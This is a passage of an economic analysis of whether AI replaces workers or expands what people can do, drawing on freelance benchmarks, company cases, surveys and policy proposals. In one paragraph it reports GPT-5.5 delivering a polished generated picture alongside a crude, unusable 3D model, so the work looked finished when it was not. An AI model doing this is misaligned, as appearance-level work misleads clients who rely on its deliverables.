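The savings from AI aren't limited to small jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

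The index leaves out a lot of paid work because Scale Labs excluded projects that require talking to the client, physical labour or months of waiting to see whether the work succeeded. That rules out customer service, where many companies have tried hardest to replace people. A freelance project also comes with written instructions and all the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants and which colleague has the data.

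Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to an ordinary job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In a later round with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

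A score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could do without 65% of its staff. If every task comes back about two-thirds done, someone still has to find and complete the missing part of each one.

### What a failed attempt costs

Whether AI saves a client money depends on what happens when it fails. Take a client who would otherwise pay a freelancer $200, the median price in the index. The client tries AI first, at a cost of $50 in computing and $20 worth of time spent checking the result, and hires the freelancer if the AI fails. (The $50 and $20 are invented.) The average saving is

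saving = p × F − (a + c)

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds, F is the freelancer's fee, a is the cost of the attempt and c is the cost of checking it.

| Freelancer's fee | Average saving if AI succeeds 16% of the time | Average saving if it succeeds 41% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$38 | $12 |
| $1,000 | $90 | $340 |

On the cheap project, using AI lost money in July but saved a little in November. On the expensive one, AI was worth trying even when it failed five times out of six. The index's own measure of cost savings is more favorable to AI because it counts a failed project as a saving of zero, even though the client has paid for the attempt and still needs a freelancer.

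The index includes only projects that somebody had already paid for, so it measures only replacement. A shop owner who would pay at most $80 for a logo would never have hired a $200 designer. An attempt with a 41% chance of producing that logo is worth about $33 to the owner but costs $70, so the owner still goes without. A client who used to pay $200, however, is already saving money.

Replacing workers becomes worthwhile sooner than expanding access in markets where some people went without a service because of its price. Those people value the service at less than its price, so they gain less than existing customers each time AI succeeds, and they need it to be cheaper or more reliable before it is worth using. Replacement loses this advantage where people went without because no expert was available. A patient in a district with no doctor may value advice at far more than a doctor's usual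 fee.

Checking may also cost more than $20. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have paid for an unusable 3D model.

Companies can't yet rely on AI to check AI's work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers about earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company can use it to help choose between models, but not to decide which deliverables to accept.

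### Why automating one step may save little

The time people spend checking can also explain why a company may use AI throughout a job and still save little. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. Its example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings.

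If AI does only one of these steps, a person has to ask for the output and check it. If AI does several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, it can pass its work from one step to the next, and the person checks only the final output. That check takes about the same effort however long the chain is.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. The data scientist needs an hour each to fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, or 180 minutes in total. Asking AI for something and checking the result takes 40 minutes, and if the result is wrong, the data scientist has to ask again. If the AI gets each step right with probability p, the expected time is

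checking every step = 3 × 40 ÷ p

checking only the report = 40 ÷ p³

| Chance that AI gets each step right | Check every step | Check only the report |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 minutes | 185 minutes |
| 70% | 171 minutes | 117 minutes |
| 90% | 133 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 99% | 121 minutes | 41 minutes |

At 60%, both methods are slower than working by hand, so the data scientist doesn't use AI, and improving from 50% to 60% saves no time. Improving from 60% to 70% saves more than an hour. Models can therefore improve for a long time while still seeming useless to a company, then suddenly become worth reorganising around. Even a nearly perfect model saves only an hour if someone checks every step.

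Chaining can also move work to AI that a person does better. If the data scientist could fetch the data by hand in 30 minutes, using a 90% reliable AI for that step alone would be slower, at 44 minutes on average. But having AI do all three steps as a chain takes 55 minutes, compared with 79 if the data scientist fetches the data and AI does the other two steps.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by comparing lists of what people do in each occupation with Anthropic's data on what AI does in practice. AI tends to do steps that come one after another. When the steps suited to AI are scattered through a job, AI does fewer of them. Among similar steps in different occupations, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also does. These results fit the model, but they depend on GPT's estimate of the order in which people do the steps.

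The model explains why some jobs with many suitable tasks may be hard to automate. A lecturer can hand AI the background research, slides and examples together, then check the finished lecture. A tutor does the same kinds of work in small pieces between a student's questions, so AI would help the tutor less until it was good enough to do the whole session.

Its weakest assumption is that checking only the final output of a chain of AI steps is enough. A data scientist who reads only the report may not notice that the AI fetched last year's sales figures by mistake. If catching such mistakes means checking every step, most of the saving from chaining disappears.

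### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known attempt to replace workers with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as before and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

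In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept its AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the system was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna therefore seems to have only partly reversed course, although critics often describe it as a failed attempt to replace workers.

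How much of the $60 million Klarna saved is a gain to anyone else depends on the quality of the answers its customers got. If some customers got worse answers, part of the saving came at their expense, and the company's accounts don't show how much.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts more completely. In July 2025 it announced 45 cuts after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls to staff by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime to keep up. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 workers they could keep their jobs.

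Both companies used AI that is now far out of date, so their problems with quality are a poor guide to what a company could achieve today. The bank also cut jobs based on a wrong forecast of how much work would remain, a mistake a company could make with any model. A company that lets go of experienced agents too early has to pay to find and train new ones.

### Employment so far

If companies had replaced workers with AI on a large scale, employment should have fallen in the jobs where people use AI most. In an analysis dated October 14, 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. *A New Study Suggests That Robots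 Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) reports that research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that AI's use at work fell short of the industry's claims.

Executives don't expect large job losses. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers imply that AI will reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Finance chiefs at large companies expected to cut jobs because of AI, while those at small companies expected to add a few. Overall, respondents expected the share of routine clerical workers to fall by more than two percentage points over three years.

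These results can be true even if AI has hurt young workers. The fall of about 13% in young workers' employment that Ide cites covers only the occupations most exposed to AI. If young workers in those occupations made up 2% of the workforce, losing 13% of them would reduce total employment by about a quarter of one per cent, which is easy to miss among the other things that affect hiring. Employers can also replace people without laying anyone off, by not hiring when someone leaves. This would affect people looking for a first job before people who already had one.

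Companies' own explanations for layoffs are less reliable. A company whose sales are falling, or which hired too many people a few years ago, may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because AI has made it more efficient. It may also be cutting jobs to help pay for chips, or because it expects AI to take over work that AI can't do yet. A layoff is good evidence of replacement only if the company keeps producing as much and AI now does the former employees' work.

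The executives had less reason to exaggerate in a research survey than in an announcement to investors. But they were estimating AI's effects, and large companies may change their plans for cuts, as Klarna did.

There are also signs that AI can increase demand for workers. EconoTimes reports that former White House economist Casey Mulligan says AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists. Furman, however, estimates that about ten people with AI could handle much of the Council of Economic Advisers' analytical work, which suggests that demand could fall. Both could be right, because an office that can answer a question in a day instead of a month may get many more questions.

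Freelancers should feel replacement early, because a client can just stop posting projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work as AI use grew. It also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers. The larger budgets could mean that clients are attempting things they couldn't afford before, or AI projects may just be bigger than a typical logo or article job.

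### Companies that used AI to sell more

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) found that American companies that invested in AI in the 2010s gained mainly by producing new things. It measured investment by how many AI specialists each company employed. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value. They also registered more trademarks and product patents, which suggests that they were growing through new products. Their output per worker didn't rise noticeably, although it should have if the main benefit had been lower labour costs.

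That was before generative AI, when companies mostly used AI to predict things, such as what a customer might buy. Babina, He and Jiang (2026) report in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* that AI investment has accompanied productivity growth in recent years, although it did not in the previous decade. They trace the gains to "organization capital", the durable knowledge that a company builds by doing its own work and that helps it produce more efficiently. For instance, an insurer might learn over a year which claims it can safely leave to AI and which its staff should see first.

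This supports Syverson's account of the J-curve, in which redesigning a company is an investment that takes time to pay off. It is less informative about replacement versus new output, because an insurer that knows which claims to automate can either cut staff or accept more customers. In both studies, well-run companies may also have hired AI specialists and grown for other reasons, although the earlier study tried to allow for this by using companies' links to universities that trained many AI graduates.

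In the executive survey, Baslandze and colleagues compared each company's stated reasons for investing in AI with its gains in revenue per worker. Companies that wanted to develop better products, or to reach and serve customers better, reported the largest gains. Wanting to cut costs was a weaker predictor of gains. This is the most direct support among these studies for the view that producing more is worth more to companies than saving on wages.

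But revenue per worker favours companies that sell more. Suppose a company uses AI to do a third of its work, lays off a third of its staff, and is forced by competition to cut its prices by a third. Its revenue per worker stays the same, even though its customers are much better off. A company that uses AI to win a rival's customers looks very productive, although the two companies together may sell no more than before.

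The gains were small. The finance chiefs thought AI had made their workers 1.8% more productive in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% in most other industries. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is probably due to revenue arriving late and to quality improvements that don't yet show up in sales. Executives may also have been too optimistic. The median company planned to spend just $35,000 on AI in 2026, so executives had good reason to expect only modest results.

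Large companies' accounts don't show much gain either. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Revenue per worker was also flat after inflation. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

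AI may have saved companies money even though margins are flat, because competition can force them to pass savings on to customers, as it did in the tax advice example. McKinsey's 37% is the share of companies that saw an effect, so it would stay the same even if the effect doubled at each of them. Still, if AI were already letting most large companies do the same work with far fewer people, revenue per worker should have risen somewhat, unless prices were falling just as fast.

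### Work that people would not have done otherwise

Few surveys cover whether people would have done the same work without AI, which is needed to separate savings from new output. Anthropic asked this in an August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, published as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that 27% of that work would not have happened without it, which comes to about 16% of all their work. Most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they were mainly using Claude as an assistant.

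These people build and sell AI, so they are hardly typical, and models have since become much better at working alone. The 27% is also a share of work, not of value. Much of it was work like extra dashboards and experiments that nobody had thought worth the time. People usually do their most important work first, so work that becomes worthwhile only when AI makes it quicker is likely to be worth less per hour than the rest.

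Some of the extra work could not have been done with any reasonable amount of staff time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations (moving programs to a new system) that would otherwise have been infeasible. One such project could be worth more than hundreds of dashboards, a difference that a survey counting hours or tasks would miss.

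National surveys measure the use of AI to replace workers better than its use for new work. In their poll, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked about work that people used to pass to a colleague or contractor. A similar question about work that nobody used to do would give a first estimate of how commonly people use AI for new work.

### More code but not much more software

Programming is a good place to look for extra output because AI does it well and researchers can count both the code and the finished programs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

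At the upper end, programmers were doing 2.8 times as much coding and releasing 1.3 times as much software, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some releases may have been better or larger, but there may also be a bottleneck. Someone has to decide what a program should do, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. An AI that only writes code doesn't speed up those steps, so in terms of Demirer and colleagues' model, the chain of steps it handles is still too short.

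If that is the whole explanation, the gap should narrow as AI takes over testing and review. The download figures are a bigger problem for anyone who expects large gains from new output, because faster review can get more programs released but can't give people more time to use them or more reasons to want them. A new calendar app adds very little value if it attracts only people who were happy with their old one.

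Download counts also leave out some of the benefit. A program that a hospital writes to schedule its own nurses may never appear in an app store, and a specialised tool with 50 users can be worth more than a game with 50,000. The extra code may therefore still be valuable, but the result shows that counting lines of code, or any other output of a single step, greatly overstates the increase in what people get.

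### Two companies with the same accounts

None of these studies can separate the money saved on existing output from the value of additional output made possible by AI. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 100 workers and $10 million in revenue. The first uses AI to do the work of nine people and lets them go, which raises revenue per worker from $100,000 to about $110,000. The second keeps everyone and sells 10% more, which also raises revenue per worker to $110,000. The two companies would look equally successful in the Apollo comparison.

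Employment figures would distinguish the two companies but wouldn't show who gained. The second company's extra $1 million could come from people who used to go without this kind of product or from a rival that lost the same amount. The nine people who left the first company might be unemployed or making something new elsewhere, in which case their output would appear in another company's accounts and no one would connect it with AI.

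A company with many branches could find out more by giving an AI tool to half of them at random. It would have to record prices, sales and staff hours, and ask a sample of new customers what they had used before. Comparing the two groups of branches would show how much labour the tool saved and how much it increased sales. The customers' answers would show roughly how many had previously gone without. The customer-support study came closest to this, but its main measure was problems resolved per hour, which rises whether a company answers more customers or employs fewer agents.

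## Why developers and firms may favour replacement

Even if capability expansion is worth more to society, companies may put most of their effort into replacement, because a seller earns only what customers will pay.

Suppose an AI agent costs $400 a month to run. An office that pays a clerk $4,000 a month could use the agent for the same work, so the seller can charge up to $4,000. If the clerk finds an equally productive job, the total gain is $3,600 a month, and the seller could collect nearly all of it. The same agent could instead advise 1,000 farmers who have no adviser. The advice raises each farmer's income by $10 a month on average, but the farmers have little cash before the harvest and will pay only 50 cents a month each. The total gain is $9,600, but the seller's profit is $100. A seller can earn even less from a basic discovery such as a theorem, because anyone can use it without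 paying.

Companies also earn far less from consumer chatbots than the chatbots are worth to users. In their March 2026 survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that only about a quarter of American users had a paid subscription. They found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued their chatbots, so a company that raised its price would probably lose customers to its rivals.

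Vendors can aim for much higher prices when they sell AI as a replacement for salaried workers. According to *AI Agents*, from Harvard's D3 Institute, OpenAI reportedly planned to charge $2,000 a month for agents aimed at high-income knowledge workers, $10,000 for software development agents and $20,000 for PhD-level research agents. The investor Tunguz writes in *Observations about agent pricing* that vendors "can price at par to a person" because they aren't yet competing on the price of each agent. Tunguz also puts labour at about 12% of large American companies' revenue and software at 1 to 3%, so a vendor that competes for wages is pursuing a much larger budget.

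But a salary is only the upper limit on an agent's price. If three companies sold equally good agents, they would undercut one another until the price was near $400, and the employer would keep most of the saving.

### Jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that misaligned incentives make firms invest too little in AI that raises the value of workers' skills. One reason is that a firm can profit from automation that makes the economy less productive.

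Some people earn more than they could in another job, perhaps because a union negotiated their pay or because the company depends on what they know. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour but could earn only $30 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $35. The firm saves $5 an hour by using the machine, and the worker loses $10. The economy loses $5, because the machine uses $35 of resources to free up labour worth only $30 elsewhere.

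Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, found evidence of this in US data from 1980 to 2016. They couldn't observe rents directly, so they used proxies such as how much pay people lose after a layoff and how rarely they quit. On average, the jobs lost to automation paid about 35% more than the workers could have earned elsewhere. Automation's cost savings raised total factor productivity by 3% over the period, but pushing people out of these jobs cancelled 60 to 90% of that gain.

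That result depends on distinguishing rents from pay for rare skills or unpleasant work. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to allow for unpleasant work, but if some workers had skills not recorded in the data, the true loss was smaller than they estimated. Their 3% is also very small compared with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that automation accounts for most productivity growth since 1950, probably in part because Jones and Tonetti include decades of improvement in machines after firms first adopted them.

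If Acemoglu and Restrepo are even roughly right, a firm that replaces workers saves more in wages than society gains. In the example, the firm saves $40 an hour, but the labour it frees is worth only $30 an hour to the economy.

Managers may also automate to weaken a union, and they may avoid tools that make their workers harder to replace. Acemoglu thinks many managers would accept a 1% fall in productivity if profits rose, according to Dizikes's *Study* (2026).

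### Layoffs that reduce other firms' sales

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a different reason for too much automation. People who lose their jobs spend less, but the firm that laid them off bears only a small part of the lost sales. In their model, each of N competing firms automates this share of its tasks:

(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the spending the industry loses for each displaced worker, and k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. If the firms could agree on the share that maximised their joint profit, they would choose (s − ℓ) ÷ k.

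Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automating it saves s = $70. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. If k is $100, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, five competing firms automate 63% each, and a very large number of firms automate nearly 70% each.

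The model shows how firms could lower their own profits by automating, at least if owners spend little of their income on the industry's products. The case that society loses is less convincing, because in the basic version the firms still sell everything they make, at lower prices, and the calculation counts the lost profits and wages but not what buyers gain. AI also produces nothing new in that version, so it can't be used to judge whether replacement or capability expansion is worth more.

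### What developers find easy to build and sell

Brynjolfsson gives practical reasons why managers ask developers for AI that replaces workers. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget. A manager can also replace a person with software at one task and measure the result, without redesigning the business or finding new customers.

Researchers have their own reasons to copy what people do. If a person can do a task, researchers know it is possible and useful. They can also score a model against human work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026). On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges preferred GPT-5.4's work to a professional's, or called it a tie, 83% of the time. A test like this can't measure the value of a tool that does something nobody does yet.

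Acemoglu and colleagues expect such choices to persist. AI companies that have learned to build and sell automation software have reason to keep improving it, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Tools that help workers do new things may need years of investment. Economists call it path dependence when earlier choices make some later ones more profitable than others. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms are neglecting pro-worker tools, but they describe this view as an informal assessment.

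They also blame the AI field's devotion to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machines that exceed all human capabilities. A company that expects AGI soon has little reason to spend years building tools for jobs that AGI would take over. Acemoglu and Johnson made a longer historical argument about technologists' choices in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, Noah Smith objects that the book's examples don't show out-of-touch technologists hurting workers by inventing the wrong things.

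A stronger objection is that companies trying to build AGI have recently also used their models on unsolved mathematics and new proteins, work that has replaced hardly anyone. The ambition to build AGI may lead them to pursue both replacement and new discoveries.

### Taxes and training

American taxes favour machines over workers. Brynjolfsson compares two businesses that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first pays payroll tax, and its employees pay income tax. In 2021 the top federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

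Suppose an employee earns $50,000 and the employer owes another 7.65% in payroll tax, for a total of $53,825. Software that does the job for $52,000 saves the employer $1,825, but without the tax it would cost $2,000 more than the employee. If the employee moves to a similar job, the tax does little harm, because the new employer is also willing to pay $53,825 for the work. It does more harm if the employee can't find such a job or stops working.

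Companies also owe no payroll tax on AI that replaces no one, such as an AI medical adviser in a district without a doctor, so the tax advantage isn't specific to replacement.

The need to train workers may push companies towards replacement more directly. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that for every dollar companies spend on machine learning, they may need to spend nine on intangible human capital, which includes their workers' skills. A company that trains people to do new things with AI may lose them to a competitor, a risk it doesn't face with automation software.

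### Workers' bargaining power

Brynjolfsson also argues that replacement weakens workers' economic and political power. Workers can demand good pay and a say in decisions partly because employers need what they know, and nobody else can own the knowledge in their heads. Once that knowledge is built into a machine, the machine's owner can control and copy it and no longer needs the worker. Brynjolfsson fears a "Turing Trap", in which people without economic power also lose the political power to change their situation.

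This argument is separate from the one about total value. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers earn 60 of them. After automation it produces 200, and workers earn 20 in wages and get 60 in government payments. Their income has risen from 60 to 80, but three-quarters of it now depends on a political decision that others could reverse. Autor and Thompson (2026) make a similar point in *Beyond Job Displacement*, saying that if human expertise lost its economic value, the central problem would be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely.

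Brynjolfsson cites trade as evidence that compensation may not last. Economists recommended free trade on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners mostly kept their gains. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) describes an older case, in which English farm labourers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took their winter work. They had no vote, and the reform of 1832 gave political power to the middle class instead. But the riots were milder or absent where there was other work, so automation's effect on workers' power also depends on whether they can find other jobs.

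Capability expansion reduces bargaining power in some cases but not others. Software that translates shop listings nobody would have paid to translate doesn't reduce the sellers' bargaining power. But a tool that lets novices do expert work makes experts easier to replace, even if it also helps people who had no expert before.

### The case for leaving the choice to the market

The market may still direct AI to valuable uses, because replacement also benefits people other than the sellers and employers who choose it. In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90% of American workers farmed. Fewer than 2% do now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and the companies that make farm machines are a tiny part of the economy. AI Frontiers attributes this to prices and bottlenecks. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, because people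 still do much of the work of processing, transporting and selling it.

On this account, workers should want AI to be far better than they are at whatever it takes over, because prices then fall steeply and people spend more on the work that machines still can't do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find instead that better AI makes excess automation worse. One important difference is that they judge the outcome by profits and wages, while AI Frontiers includes what people gain as customers. Those gains belong in any measure of total value, but they are little comfort to someone who has lost a job and can't find another.

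AI Frontiers agrees that a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker can replace the worker without making products much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo's $35 machine is an example.

Companies can also profit from new products, as the survey of American finance chiefs suggests. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer, writes that customers are asking how to reinvent their companies around AI. Dresser has a strong incentive to make customers sound ambitious, but a company that wants to reinvent itself is looking for more than lower support costs.

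Gans objects that Acemoglu and colleagues never clearly identify what the market prices wrongly. With fossil fuels, it was pollution, which companies didn't have to pay for. His objection seems too harsh, since rents and the training problem can both make private profit differ from social value. Gans is more convincing when he doubts that anyone can pick the right technologies beforehand. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) points out that spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis and that GPS helped make ride-hailing possible. Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that telling tools that help workers from tools that replace them is harder in practice than in theory, which is partly why he favours broad support for training over rules about particular technologies.

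### What OpenAI promises and what it sells

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which sounds like replacement. But in May 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wants to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them" (Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*). He also said that month that a "jobs apocalypse" was unlikely. He had let AI answer his messages but went back to writing some replies himself, because people care about dealing with other people (The Star's *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026)).

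Altman had sounded less reassuring before. In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero, according to Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*. In March 2026 he said nobody knew what to do about AI's effect on the balance between labour and capital, according to Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026). OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles mentions AGI twice, down from 12 times in the 2018 version, but the company has kept its definition of AGI.

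OpenAI's change in tone may be sincere, but it also serves the company's interests. Polls show Americans turning against AI, and The Star reports that OpenAI was preparing to go public, perhaps at a valuation of $1 trillion. Talk of helping workers also sets OpenAI apart from Anthropic, since Amodei has warned loudly about job losses.

OpenAI's products can replace workers or expand what people can do. A company that has cut its legal team can use a model to draft contracts, and a tenant who can't afford a lawyer can use the same model to understand a lease. In the chatbot survey, 83% of users sought information and 55% wanted practical guidance, and much of that probably replaced no paid work. Companies are more likely to buy agents that can complete whole tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85%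 of their AI output with Codex, its agent. This figure doesn't show whether OpenAI hires fewer lawyers or gets legal work done that it used to skip.

A seller's prices are better evidence than its mission statement of how it expects buyers to use its product. An agent that costs $2,000 a month makes sense to an employer who compares it with a salary, but not to an individual such as a tenant.

### Four policy proposals

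Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine directions for policy, and four of them would affect the choice between replacement and capability expansion fairly directly.

**Public purchasing.** A government can pay for AI that helps people who can't afford it. In the farming example, it could pay the seller $1,000 a month to provide advice worth $10,000, which would make the service profitable. American governments already have such buying power in health and education. Government insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. After a 2009 law offered hospitals financial incentives to adopt electronic health records, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.

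That precedent shows that public money can spread a technology, but it doesn't show that patients benefit. Clinicians might ignore a tool their health service buys, as many at Penda ignored good warnings, or the service might use the tool to cut staff when money is short. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest competitions with prizes, which would let an agency pay for results. But improvements in health can take years to measure, so the agency may reward whatever it can measure sooner.

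Taxing hiring, training, equipment and software equally would remove the tax advantage of replacing a $50,000 employee with $52,000 software. Raising taxes on software to achieve this would also make AI advice more expensive for people who have no adviser. Cutting payroll taxes instead would avoid that problem but reduce government revenue.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would tax automation. In their model, the right tax per automated task is ℓ × (1 − 1/N), or $28 in the example with five firms, and it reduces automation from 63% to 35%. They find that a universal basic income would raise living standards but leave firms' incentive to automate unchanged. In practice, a tax office would have to decide which of an AI system's tasks a person would otherwise have done, and companies would have an incentive to claim that the work was new.

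**Rights over workers' expertise.** Neowin reports that King, the maker of *Candy Crush*, laid off developers who had just finished building AI tools to generate the game's levels. Stronger legal rights could let workers demand payment when a company trains AI on their work, but an employer might make new staff sign those rights away. If workers could refuse permission, tools such as the support agents' assistant might never be built. Paying workers for useful examples would preserve more of the benefit than letting them block the training.

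If licensing rules were looser, nurse practitioners with good AI tools could do some work that only doctors may do now. This could bring care to patients who have no doctor and lower the price for those who do. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted giving nurse practitioners a wider role, so doctors may block the change. Regulators could also loosen the rules before the tools are accurate enough to help. Even if the change worked well for patients, it would probably reduce some doctors' pay, which is why Gans doubts that doctors would call it pro-worker.

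## Whether people still add value as AI improves

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to support AI that works with people. That would be a poor investment if people only add value to the AI's work for a few more years. An AI good enough to help an expert may soon be good enough to do the work alone, and keeping the expert involved would then mostly add cost and delay.

In chess and Go, "centaur" teams of a person and a program briefly beat both people and programs playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that a human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think the same may now be happening in customer service. They expect collaboration to last where AI improves slowly, either because developers have little to gain from improving it or because matching human performance stays too expensive.

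### How reliable a replacement has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that a tool has to be almost flawless to replace an expert but not to help one. Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that produces false numbers or a robot surgeon that fails halfway through a bypass. A stethoscope can be useful even if it doesn't reveal every patient's condition, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

Mistakes do matter less when someone catches them, but this sets the bar for replacement too high. An employer only needs AI whose mistakes cost less than having someone look for them. Suppose a mistake costs $1,000, an expert's check costs $50, and the expert catches 80% of mistakes. Checking is worthwhile if

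error rate × 0.8 × $1,000 > $50

which means the AI has to be wrong more than 6.25% of the time. At an error rate of 20%, each check saves $110 on average. At 2%, it loses $34.

If a mistake costs $100,000, checking is worthwhile until the AI's error rate falls below about 0.06%, so surgery should keep human checkers for longer than billing. But experts also overrule correct answers. If they overrule 2% of the AI's correct answers, checking adds more mistakes than it removes once the AI's error rate falls below about 2.4%. This holds even if checking is free, and however serious the mistakes are.

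Falling error rates therefore weaken the reply, though AI is still far from these thresholds on much work. In November 2026, the best AI system failed almost 60% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together on the same task. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

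Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which performed better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse, with an effect size of -0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

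In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore advice about it. If so, a person may stop being useful soon after the AI becomes better at the task than they are. The analysis required scores for people alone and AI alone, so it leaves out one kind of capability expansion: tasks that neither can do without the other.

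Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably has little on the newest models.

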